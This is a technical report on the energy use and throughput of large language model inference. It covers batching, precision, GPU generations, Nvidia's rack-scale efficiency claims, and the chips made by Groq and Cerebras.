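Long prompts can remove most of the benefit of batching. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an H200 and had it write only 10 tokens per request. They compared the energy per output token for a single request with that for a batch of 16:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Gain from batching 16 requests |
|---|---|
| 512 | 6.31 times |
| 1,024 | 3.19 times |
| 2,048 | 1.85 times |
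| 4,096 | 1.17 times |

They attribute the decline to the growing KV cache. But with such short answers, most of the decline probably comes from prefill. Their own model of energy use makes it possible to check:

energy of a batch = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per step

The fixed energy covers reading the prompts and setting up. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a batch of 16 requests used 1,190 joules to write 10 tokens per request and 5,930 joules to write 512. The 502 additional steps therefore used about 9.4 joules each. At that rate, the first 10 steps would use about 94 joules, or 8% of the 1,190.

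Nearly all the rest must have gone into reading the prompts (prefill), where batching saves little because a single long prompt already keeps the GPU busy. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) also reports that prefill energy per token stayed constant for Llama 3.1 8B as the batch grew.

The figure of 1.17 therefore applies to jobs such as sorting long documents into categories, where the model reads a lot and writes almost nothing. When the same model wrote 512 tokens per request, batching still cut the energy per token by a factor of 3.7 for prompts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 11.2 for prompts of 512. Vellaisamy and colleagues mostly used basic software rather than a production serving program. In one of their tests, a more efficient attention program halved the energy for a batch of 16, so commercial servers may keep more of the gain from batching.

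The formula also shows how joules per token can mislead. In the 4,096-token example, going from 10 to 512 output tokens reduced the energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the energy of reading the prompts was spread over more tokens, but the total energy rose fivefold. The trend reverses for very long answers, as the cache grows. For Llama 3.1 8B with short prompts, the energy per token rose from 0.55 joules with 128 output tokens to 2.36 with 8,192.

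*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) measured only decoding, on four small models running on an A100, so the effect of the cache alone is easier to see. In OPT-1.3B, where every attention head has its own keys and values, going from one copy to eight cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with 128 tokens of text but only 3.1 with 1,800. In Gemma 2 2B, whose heads share keys and values, the factor fell only from 7.5 to 6.1. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing keys and values, but the result is what the size of the caches would suggest.

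### Precision

Chen and colleagues calculated that storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would roughly double the tokens per joule of Llama 3.1 70B at any given number of copies. Chung and colleagues measured much smaller savings across their models, and none at all in small batches:

| Copies | 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy | 8-bit was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | +30% | 1 of 7 |
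| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | 11 of 13 |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | 11 of 12 |

To run a model in 8 bits, the GPU has to convert the numbers that pass between layers to 8 bits and rescale the results, and these small operations keep it waiting on memory. In a small batch, there is too little arithmetic for the faster 8-bit units to make up for this extra work. For Qwen 3 235B on eight H100s, 8-bit used more energy at batches of 8 and 16 and less from 32 upwards. In the middle range of batch sizes, 8-bit was usually faster but saved energy in fewer than half the comparisons.

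The table leaves out Qwen 3 Coder 480B, whose 8-bit version used more energy at every batch size. At the time, vLLM could not split the attention calculation for each request across all GPUs in this version, so it gave each GPU different requests. GPUs with short texts drew static power while they waited for those with long ones, and this wasted energy outweighed the advantage of the 8-bit format.

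The savings are more reliable on fully loaded servers. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit models. The 8-bit version used less energy in 27 of the pairs, and 27% less on average, with no measurable loss in test scores. The average saving ranged from 16% on a consumer GPU to 31% on a workstation GPU.

With 4-bit weights, energy per token depends heavily on the software that handles them. When *Towards Green AI* (2026) tested long outputs from very short prompts, two 4-bit methods, HQQ and Quanto, produced barely a quarter as much output per joule as full precision. In Verma's tests on Qwen 3 32B, another 4-bit method, AWQ, used 36% less energy than 16-bit for one copy and 24% less for 64. Unlike 8-bit, which did worst in small batches, AWQ saved most with a single copy, probably because it compresses only the weights and leaves the arithmetic at 16 bits. That helps most when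 reading weights uses most of the energy.

Four-bit formats can also reduce quality. When Verma ran Llama 3.1 8B in Nvidia's 4-bit format, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 85.8% to 82.0%.

### A second GPU

Adding GPUs at a fixed batch size nearly always increases the energy per token. Chung and colleagues measured an increase in every comparison on B200s and in 93% of those on H100s. Adding GPUs also usually shortens the delay between tokens, which fell in 81% of the B200 comparisons and in all of the H100 comparisons.

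A second GPU can still save energy if it makes room for a larger batch. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has about 65 gigabytes of weights. One H100 leaves at most 15 gigabytes for caches and everything else, so Chung and colleagues could run no more than 64 copies at once. Two H100s leave about 95 gigabytes, which was enough for 2,048 copies and lowered the minimum energy per token they could reach by 68%.

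Adding a second GPU saved no energy on B200s. A single B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and could already run 3,072 copies of the model, so a second one only added communication. In these measurements, doubling the hardware either saved two thirds of the energy or wasted some, depending on how much memory the first GPU had left over.

Having too little memory can be worse than having too many GPUs. Yang and Armour ran two models that were too large for their GPU by keeping 57% of one model's weights and 91% of the other's in the slower memory of the attached CPU. Throughput was 4% to 22% of the trend for models that fitted, and each token took 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy as that trend.

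### Newer GPUs

Chung and colleagues compared the most efficient configurations of the B200 and the older H100 that met the same limit on the delay between tokens. The limits were 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds, which correspond to 20, 10 and 4 tokens a second for each copy. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35%. Its energy use ranged from 82% less than the H100's to 53% more.

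The largest saving came with Qwen 3 235B on reasoning problems, and the B200's larger memory probably explains much of it. The model's 16-bit weights take up about 470 of the 640 gigabytes on an eight-GPU H100 server, which leaves little room for long caches.

The B200 did worst under the 50-millisecond limit. For Qwen 3 30B with reasoning, one B200 could run only 64 copies within that limit, while two H100s ran 128 and used less energy per token. For an 8-bit version of Qwen 3 235B, eight H100s running 192 copies also used less energy per token than two B200s running 64. Splitting the model across more GPUs shortened each step enough to allow a bigger batch, which saved more energy than using the newer chip did.

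Even 20 tokens a second is slow for a commercial service, so these results are weak evidence about which GPU runs fast copies more efficiently. They also come from servers with at most eight GPUs, not the 72-GPU racks for which Nvidia claims 25- to 50-fold gains.

The H200 has the same type of processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and its energy savings can depend on whether the operator uses the extra memory. At equal batch sizes, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that the H200 used 16–39% less energy per token than the H100 for dense models. For OLMoE the result varied, and in one setting the H200 used 22% more. Chen and colleagues projected a much larger gain for Llama 3.1 70B with 8,192 tokens of text, from 7.4 to 15.6 tokens per joule. Their calculation uses the extra memory to hold 44 copies instead of 22.

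### How the factors act on one another

Chung and colleagues combine their results in a causal diagram. It links a company's choices, such as the model, batch size, precision, and type and number of GPUs, to the time, energy and throughput per watt that the company measures. The choices affect these measurements through conditions that the company doesn't set directly, mainly how much memory is free, how fully the GPU is used and how much delay the application can tolerate.

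For GPT-OSS 120B, a second H100 adds memory for a larger batch, which keeps the GPUs busier and reduces each token's share of the static power. With B200s, adding memory does not increase the batch size, because memory was not what limited it. Lower precision reduces the work for each token, but converting between number formats can leave the GPU less fully used. The batch size determines which effect is larger.

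When the GPU is the bottleneck, a company faces a trade-off between speed and energy. It can adjust the balance by changing the batch size, within the limits set by memory and the delay that users accept. When something else holds up the GPU, such as a CPU that prepares images too slowly, fixing the problem makes the system both faster and more energy-efficient.

The diagram helps explain a measured result, but it doesn't predict how many joules a new configuration will use. It also leaves out the GPUs' power limits and clock speeds, which affect energy use but which Chung and colleagues did not vary.

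Their results partly support the idea that a company can't simply buy efficiency. Adding a second GPU or switching to 8-bit weights saved energy in some configurations and wasted it in others. New GPUs are the main exception, since the B200 used less energy than the older GPU in 88% of the comparisons. But each comparison used the best of the many configurations that Chung and colleagues had tried on each GPU. A company that kept its old settings on new hardware might save less, particularly if it didn't increase the batch size to use the additional memory.

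### Why a model has no single energy per token

Qwen 3 32B used 12.85 joules per token on an H100 with one copy, 0.30 with 64 copies, and 0.151 on a B200 with 512 copies holding conversations. The highest figure is 85 times the lowest, even though the weights were the same. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured an even wider spread, with 0.19 joules per token for a batch of 16 requests to Llama 3.2 1B and 85 for a single request to Llama 3.1 8B with an 8,192-token prompt and a 10-token answer. Most of the energy for that single request probably went into reading the prompt, but the calculation divides it among only the ten output tokens.

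Models might still be ranked by efficiency even if none has a fixed energy per token. When Yang and Armour ran the same models on four kinds of hardware under full load, the energy used changed by up to a factor of about four, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The ranking of models by energy per token changes with the load. OLMoE used nearly four times as much energy per token as Llama 3.1 8B for single requests with 512-token prompts, but less than half as much in batches of 16 with 2,048-token prompts. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a public rating of models, is measured with one request at a time and could therefore rank a model higher even if it uses more energy on a busy server.

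## DeepSeek models on Nvidia's 72-GPU racks

Nvidia advertises far larger efficiency gains than the median 35% energy saving that Chung and colleagues measured for the B200 over the H100. In February 2026, Nvidia announced that its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, could produce up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt running DeepSeek-R1 as its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, published that July, puts the gain at up to 25 times for the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20 times for GLM-5.1 and 10 times for Kimi K2.6. It also reports that performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 rose by up to five times in a single month, which Nvidia credits to software.

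Anyone can download both DeepSeek models, which are mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. Nearly all of its 61 layers contain 256 experts each, and a small network called a router sends each token to eight of them, so a token uses only 37 billion parameters. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and 384 experts per layer, and uses 49 billion parameters for each token.

In a rack-scale system, all the GPUs in a rack share a network as fast as the one inside a single server. The table shows how Nvidia's systems differ, with figures for the Vera Rubin rack, the newest, from Tom's Hardware:

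| System | GPUs on one fast network | Memory per GPU (GB) | Memory bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 80 | 3.35 |
| B200 server | 8 | 180 | 8 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 192 | 8 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 288 | 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 | 22 |

### The InferenceX benchmark

Nvidia's 50-fold and 25-fold figures come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark. SemiAnalysis runs each model with many numbers of copies and many ways of dividing it among GPUs. For each set-up, it records the speed of each copy and the throughput per GPU. The best set-ups for each system form a curve of speed against throughput, and SemiAnalysis compares two systems by comparing their throughput at the same speed.

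Most throughput figures in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) count both input and output tokens. In the common test with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, eight out of nine tokens are input, so these figures are not comparable with the output rates in earlier sections. The prompts are random text and the software does not reuse caches between requests, so Patel, Quilici and Shan expect real services to perform at least as well. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD help tune the set-ups.

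SemiAnalysis calculates its figures per megawatt by dividing throughput by an estimate of the power that a data centre has to reserve for each GPU, including overheads such as cooling, rather than by measuring energy use. For a B200, this estimate is about 2.17 kilowatts, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. This is a sensible measure for a company that has no spare power capacity, but a GPU that often waits may use much less energy than the figure implies.

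### Experts on 8 GPUs and on 72

Operators usually place whole experts on individual GPUs. With eight GPUs, each GPU holds 32 of the 256 experts in every layer of DeepSeek-R1. Sending each copy's results to its experts and back takes about 120 exchanges per step.

Large batches use nearly all the experts, so the GPUs read nearly all the weights at every step. At 4 bits per weight, these take up about 335 gigabytes. If eight B200 GPUs split the weights, each reads about 42 gigabytes, which takes about 5.2 milliseconds. A company with 32 GPUs could run four such instances, but each GPU would still read 42 gigabytes. If it spread a single instance over all 32, each GPU would read about 10.5 gigabytes in 1.3 milliseconds. Each reading of an expert would serve four times as many copies, and each GPU would have about 31 gigabytes more memory for KV caches. The actual saving is somewhat smaller,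 because every GPU usually stores all the weights outside the experts.

A group of 32 B200 GPUs spans several servers, so it has to use the slower network between them. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second within a server but only 50 between servers. On the fast network, a GPU can start work on the first results to arrive while the rest are still in transit, which hides most of the delay. On the slow network, the same exchange takes up to 18 times as long, and the GPUs have to wait. Operators therefore keep each group of experts within a single eight-GPU server, although every GPU then has to read more weights.

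The GB200 NVL72 uses the same generation of chip as the B200 but connects 72 of them on the fast network. SemiAnalysis compared the two in May 2026 on DeepSeek-R1, with 4-bit weights and 1,024 tokens each of input and output:

| Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | GB200 NVL72: throughput per GPU | B200: throughput per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 |
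| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |

At low speeds the batches are so large that even a small group of GPUs can use the weights for many tokens each time it reads them. The rack's best set-up at 18 tokens a second kept its experts in groups of only four GPUs. At very high speeds the batches are so small that each exchange between GPUs carries little data, so its fixed delay matters more than the bandwidth. The large network helps most at speeds in between, where the rack spread its experts over 32 GPUs.

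The gap can peak at different speeds. In February, Patel and colleagues found that a GB200 had almost three times the output of a B200 at 60 tokens a second, but almost no advantage at 130. The software had changed by May, and the test settings may have differed too.

Very small batches also call for dividing the model differently. With four copies, at most 32 of the 256 experts have work at any layer, so some GPUs would sit idle if each held whole experts. Operators instead cut every expert into slices and give each GPU one, which keeps all the GPUs busy but requires more communication. Patel and colleagues found that whole experts work better from about 32 copies, when 50–60% of the experts are active.

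Even with a faster network, running each copy of a model faster means running fewer copies. At 18 tokens a second per copy, 32 GPUs in the GB200 rack ran 16,130 copies, or about 500 per GPU. At 164 tokens a second, 36 GPUs ran 180 copies, or five per GPU. Each copy ran nine times as fast, but the number of copies per GPU fell by 99%.

### Four-bit numbers

Hopper GPUs do arithmetic on numbers of 8 bits or more, while Blackwell GPUs (the B200, GB200 and GB300) can also use 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 codes, which in Nvidia's NVFP4 format stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Each group of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor that the GPU multiplies them by, so the same codes can represent very small weights in one group and large weights in another. With the scale factor, each weight takes 4.5 bits.

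Using 4 bits instead of 8 nearly halves the data that a GPU has to read and store, and a GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit. The benefit depends on the rest of the system. For example, faster arithmetic leaves less time for GPUs to exchange data while they compute, so a slow network probably becomes a bigger problem.

Patel and colleagues' results suggest that the 4-bit format increases output per GPU by a factor of perhaps 1.5. A GB300 rack running DeepSeek-R1 produced up to 100 times as much per GPU as H100s when the rack used 4-bit numbers and the H100s used 8-bit, and up to 65 times as much when both used 8-bit. The model scored very slightly lower on school mathematics problems with 4-bit numbers, but these problems are so easy for it that they reveal little about any loss of quality.

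### Separate GPUs for prefill and decoding

If the same GPUs handle both prefill and decoding, every new prompt interrupts the copies that are already writing. Large services therefore use a separate group of GPUs for each phase, and choose the batch size and how to divide the model separately for each group. The prefill group has to send its KV cache to the decoding group. For DeepSeek-R1 and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the cache is about 500 megabytes. One GPU would send it in 10 milliseconds over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link, or in 0.6 milliseconds over the rack's network.

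The best ratio of prefill groups to decoding groups depends on the length of the prompts and the speed of the copies. For long prompts and slow copies, the best set-ups that Patel and colleagues found had up to four prefill groups for each decoding group. For fast copies, one prefill group could supply three or four decoding groups, because fewer requests arrived at a time.

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks illustrate how memory, precision and separation depend on each other. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory and 4-bit arithmetic speed of the GB200, but the same memory bandwidth and network. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 produced 1.2 times as much output per GPU as the GB200 at 16 tokens a second, 2.8 times as much at 27 and 1.5 times as much at 36.

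SemiAnalysis attributes the peak to memory. V4 Pro's weights take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four GB300 GPUs have 1,152 gigabytes, enough to hold the weights and form a prefill group, while four GB200 GPUs have only 768, which is too little. The GB300 rack ran about 51 copies per GPU at 26 tokens a second, compared with 13 to 16 on the GB200 at similar speeds. But this GB300 set-up spread the experts over 16 GPUs for decoding, and none of the GB200 set-ups tested did, so part of the gap may come from which set-ups engineers had prepared.

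### A fivefold gain from software

DataCenterNews reports that Nvidia achieved its fivefold gain on DeepSeek V4 with two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A blog post from PyTorch, the machine-learning software project, documents a gain of the same size with SGLang. When V4 Pro came out in April 2026, a GB300 rack processed about 2,200 tokens a second per GPU, with each copy running at about 50 tokens a second. By June, the rack processed about 11,200 tokens a second per GPU.

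Part of that gain came from switching on multi-token prediction, which the April figure did not include. This is a form of speculative decoding in which extra parts of the model predict the next few tokens. Throughput rose 2.1-fold at 40 tokens a second when neither measurement used the technique, and 2.6-fold at 80 tokens a second when both did.

Engineers achieved the rest in many small steps. They merged separate operations and switched the numbers passing through the experts from 8 to 4 bits. They also accounted for cache memory more accurately, which allowed larger batches. In one run, a one-line fix to a scaling error raised the share of guessed tokens that the model accepted from 57% to 70%.

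Shan and colleagues found a smaller gain on B200s. At 50 tokens a second, throughput on the same hardware rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in about six weeks.

The software is open source, so companies could get these gains for free, but only after engineers at Nvidia and elsewhere had done the work. New software can also fail without warning. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, at first could not handle layers as wide as V4 Pro's. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the error message instead of the limitation, and the program produced invalid text until SemiAnalysis fixed it.

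### Where AMD matches Nvidia

AMD's MI355X, which competes with the B200, does well when it needs only some of these techniques. Patel and colleagues compared the two in February 2026:

| Model and set-up | MI355X compared with B200 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit, one server | Higher throughput at low speeds with the same software (SGLang), and better value for money in most cases |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit, separate prefill | Slightly ahead at some middle speeds with SGLang, but behind Nvidia's own software |
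| GPT-OSS 120B, one server | Lower throughput, but cheaper per token at high throughput |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit, separate prefill | Far behind |

In these cases, AMD's GPUs do better on throughput or cost, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's use much less power per token on every workload.

The MI355X was competitive when it used 4-bit numbers on one server, and when it used separate prefill at 8 bits. When engineers combined the two techniques, it often did worse than a single server, although calculations by both SemiAnalysis and AMD indicated that it should do better. Patel and colleagues blame the software. This is good evidence that efficiency depends on how well the parts work together.

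Software also explains much of AMD's later progress. When V4 Pro came out, the MI355X ran copies of the model at one or two tokens a second, and AMD's engineers raised its throughput more than a hundredfold within about a month. The MI355X still trails Nvidia's rack, and the gap grows with speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T*, the GB300 rack produces 7 times as many tokens per GPU as the MI355X when each copy runs at 47 tokens a second, 11 times as many at 82 and 18 times as many at 116.

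In July 2026, AMD launched Helios, its first rack-scale system. Its 72 GPUs have 31.1 terabytes of memory, 50% more than a Vera Rubin rack. SemiAnalysis was still waiting for Helios benchmark results at the time. In February, it had predicted that customers would not use Helios in production until the second quarter of 2027.

### How 50-fold and 35% can both be true

A 35% saving in energy means about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. Nvidia's figure is more than thirty times larger, but the two comparisons have little in common:

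| | Chung and colleagues | Nvidia's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 46 models, many of them small | DeepSeek-R1 |
| GPUs on one fast network | At most 8 for both generations | 8 for Hopper, 72 for the GB300 |
| Precision | The same for both generations | 8-bit for Hopper, 4-bit for the GB300 |
| Software | vLLM on one server | Separate prefill, widely spread experts and multi-token prediction |
| Speed of each copy | At least 4, 10 or 20 tokens per second | High speeds, where the gain is largest |
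| Power | Energy measured at the GPUs | Estimated power reserved for the whole system |
| Result | Median of 72 comparisons | Highest ratio |

Speed probably makes the most difference to Blackwell's advantage over Hopper. Patel and colleagues calculated that, per dollar, Blackwell racks produce 9.7 times as many tokens as Hopper at 40 tokens a second and up to 65 times as many at 116. The ratio rises sharply as the required speed approaches the older system's maximum, because that system can then run only a few copies per GPU. Beyond that maximum, the older system can't produce any tokens at the required speed, so the ratio is infinite. An "up to" figure therefore depends heavily on how close the comparison is to the older system's limit.

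Most companies would have run DeepSeek-R1 on H100s more slowly than 116 tokens a second, with larger batches. A company that replaces H100s with a GB300 rack should therefore expect less than a 50-fold gain at its old speed, though it can also run its copies much faster. For a small model that processes documents overnight, 35% is probably the better guide.

Rack-scale systems may offer no advantage when speed doesn't matter. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, lists DeepSeek-R1 at about 8,800 tokens a second per GPU on an eight-GPU B300 server and 8,700 on GB300 racks. The B200 server also produced more tokens per GPU than the GB200 rack, at 7,300 a second compared with 6,800.

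### Vera Rubin

Claims about the efficiency of Nvidia's newest rack vary just as widely. In July 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, reported that a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1 produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack at the same speed. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) point out in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that the GB200 result used software from 2025. They put the gain over a GB300 with current software at about 2 times for speeds up to 100 tokens a second, 4 times near 200 and 5.4 times at 300, where the GB300 was close to its limit. Only the Rubin rack could run the model at 350. CoreWeave took its measurements on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

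Much of the gain at high speeds probably comes from memory bandwidth, which is 2.8 times that of the GB300. Rubin GPUs can also store each weight as a 3-bit code that picks one of eight values from a table. Each block of 512 weights has its own table, so a weight takes up 3.125 bits, counting the table. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on about four GPUs instead of six. Whether it would remain as accurate depends on how well engineers can choose the eight values.

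In August, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt for V4 Pro on recorded coding sessions, in which an agent's text grows to hundreds of thousands of tokens. On the same work, the GB300 reached up to 15 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. The next month, however, Nvidia's gain over the GB300 was at most 2.5 times on DeepSeek-R1 in an MLPerf test, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026). In November, Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026) announced more than 10 times the previous generation's throughput per watt on a new MLPerf test of AI agents.

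In SemiAnalysis' own tests on coding agents, which Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reported in September, the Rubin rack had up to 67 times the GB300's throughput per dollar at 170 tokens a second. But SemiAnalysis estimated that with each rack in its most profitable set-up, Rubin would earn only 39% more revenue per gigawatt.

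## Groq and Cerebras: chips built for fast generation

On GPU racks, throughput falls steeply when each copy of a model has to run at several hundred tokens a second. Two American companies, Groq and Cerebras, designed chips for those speeds. Their chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip, instead of in HBM beside it. Groq links hundreds of small chips, which it calls language processing units (LPUs). Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, while other manufacturers cut each wafer into many chips.

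Nvidia has since adopted Groq's approach. It hired most of Groq's engineers and buys Groq's chips to use alongside its own GPUs, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026).

### Reading the weights in microseconds

An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. Cerebras' WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and can read 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) a second, according to PSC's *System Specifications*, so it can read everything in about 2 microseconds. The table adds Nvidia's figures for the Groq 3 LPU and those of Cerebras (2026) for the WSE-3 Turbo, a faster version of the same wafer:

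| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read the whole memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 24 milliseconds |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 | 150 | 3.3 microseconds |
| WSE-3 | 44 | 21,000 | 2.1 microseconds |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 44 | 43,200 | 1.0 microsecond |

The wafer is fast because its memory is spread among 900,000 small cores. Each core has about 49 kilobytes next to it, and all the cores can read their memory at the same time. HBM, by contrast, is on separate chips and sends data over a limited number of connections.

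Moving data shorter distances also saves energy. The CS-3, the system built around one WSE-3, draws at most 23 kilowatts, according to Cerebras. At that power and full memory bandwidth, the whole system uses about 0.14 picojoules per bit read, while an H100 uses nearly 12 picojoules just to fetch a bit from HBM. In practice, the wafer rarely reads at full bandwidth, so the saving per token is much smaller.

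SRAM's drawback is its low capacity. It typically uses six transistors to store a bit, while HBM uses one transistor and a capacitor. At six transistors per bit, the wafer's 44 gigabytes take up about half of its 4 trillion transistors. The wafer has more than 50 times the area of an H100's processor but holds only about half as much data as the HBM beside that processor.

### How many chips a model needs

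The next table shows how many chips it takes just to hold a model's weights at 16 bits:

| Model size | Weights (GB) | Groq 3 LPUs | Cerebras wafers | GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 140 | 280 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 | 4,000 | 46 | 7 |

Nvidia's LPU rack, the Groq 3 LPX, holds 256 chips, so even the smaller model doesn't quite fit in one rack, and the larger model would need 16. Lower precision greatly reduces the number of chips needed. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters would fit on about 1,000 LPUs or 12 wafers.

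KV caches also need memory. Four wafers have 36 gigabytes left after storing Llama 3 70B, enough for the caches of about 13 copies with 8,192 tokens of text each. With longer texts, the caches can need far more memory than the weights. In *Serving Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from Nvidia, Sankaralingam calculates that one copy of Llama 3 70B with 4,000 tokens of text needs 64 gigabytes, which fits on two wafers. Thirty-two copies with 128,000 tokens each need 704 gigabytes, or 16 wafers.

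*Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, SemiAnalysis, 2026) gives a larger example. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to run with a million-token limit on text, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Forty wafers cost over $20 million and draw about 1 megawatt. At 4 bits, the weights take about 800 gigabytes of the 40 wafers' memory, which leaves 960 gigabytes for caches, or 3.75 gigabytes per request.

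An operator can fit more copies of a model into the same memory by limiting the length of the text each copy processes. For this reason, Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 Sol model to 256,000 tokens on Cerebras hardware, instead of the full million.

### Splitting a model into stages

GPUs usually split each layer of a model among themselves so that they can read its weights in parallel. A single wafer reads its weights almost instantly, so wafers don't need to split layers. Cerebras instead gives each wafer a block of consecutive layers. With Llama 3 70B on four wafers, the first could run layers 1 to 20 and pass its results to the second, which would run layers 21 to 40, and so on. Engineers call this arrangement a pipeline and each wafer a stage.

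A pipeline of four CS-3 systems running Llama 3 70B needs only four transfers per token, including the one that returns the new token to the first wafer, and they take about 20 microseconds in total. If the four systems instead shared every layer, they would need the 320 exchanges per token that Erdil counts. At 5 microseconds each, those exchanges alone would take 1.6 milliseconds and limit a copy of the model to 625 tokens a second.

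The newer CS-4 system cuts the delay to 3 microseconds through a switch, or 2 over a direct link. Xie and colleagues consider even that too slow for spreading the experts in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model over several wafers, so all of a layer's experts have to fit on one wafer.

A copy occupies only one stage at a time, and it can't start its next token until the last stage has finished the current one. A single copy on 40 wafers would leave 39 of them idle, so keeping them all busy takes at least 40 copies, each at a different stage. Adding wafers makes room for more copies or a larger model but doesn't speed up any copy.

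### What limits speed once reading is fast

In 2024, Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens a second with 16-bit weights. TechRadar's *Nvidia's closest rival once again obliterates cloud giants in AI performance* reports that figure, along with speeds of 13 to 30 tokens a second on the services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. At 969 tokens a second, each token took about 1.03 milliseconds. The specifications of the hardware suggest where that time went:

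| Step | Time per token (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Reading 810 GB of weights | 39 |
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 7 |
| Transfers between 19 wafers | 95 |
| Everything else | about 890 |

This assumes that Cerebras did not use speculative decoding. The model has 126 layers, so "everything else" comes to about 7 microseconds per layer. The cores probably spent most of that time passing partial results across the wafer, waiting for one another, and doing arithmetic below peak speed. If so, the wafer was limited mainly by the same kind of synchronisation that limits GPUs, though on a much smaller scale.

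This kind of waiting also helps explain why Groq's older chips gained so little speed from their much higher bandwidth. Groq tries to reduce the waiting with software that decides in advance exactly when each chip will compute, send and receive, so the chips don't have to signal each other that data is ready. According to ServeTheHome, this also makes power use predictable, so the rack can request more current just before it needs it.

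### Speeds in 2026

OpenAI is the best-known AI company to serve models on Cerebras hardware. In early 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second on the WSE-3. Techzine's *OpenAI ruilt met GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Nvidia in voor Cerebras* describes it as OpenAI's first GPT model that doesn't run on Nvidia chips. In August, OpenAI began offering the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers to selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed.

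Cerebras reports that its CS-4, which went on sale that month, runs GPT-OSS 120B at more than 4,400 tokens a second. The fastest result for Nvidia's LPX is 3,400 tokens a second, which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of text.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second for each copy | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras wafers | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
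| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | WSE-3 | Over 1,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-OSS 120B | CS-4 | Over 4,400 | Cerebras |

Nvidia says the LPX is four times as fast as its nearest competitor on Gemma. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Artificial Analysis tested the LPX on a private service before release, while the competing results came from public services. A private service can dedicate its hardware to one user, so the LPX's lead may be smaller when both systems serve many customers.

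Cerebras' claim to be up to 30 times faster than GPUs also needs careful interpretation. It implies that GPUs generate about 150 tokens a second, but they can go faster if operators run very few copies at once. With specialised software, eight B200s ran a single copy of GLM-5, a larger model, at 494 tokens a second.

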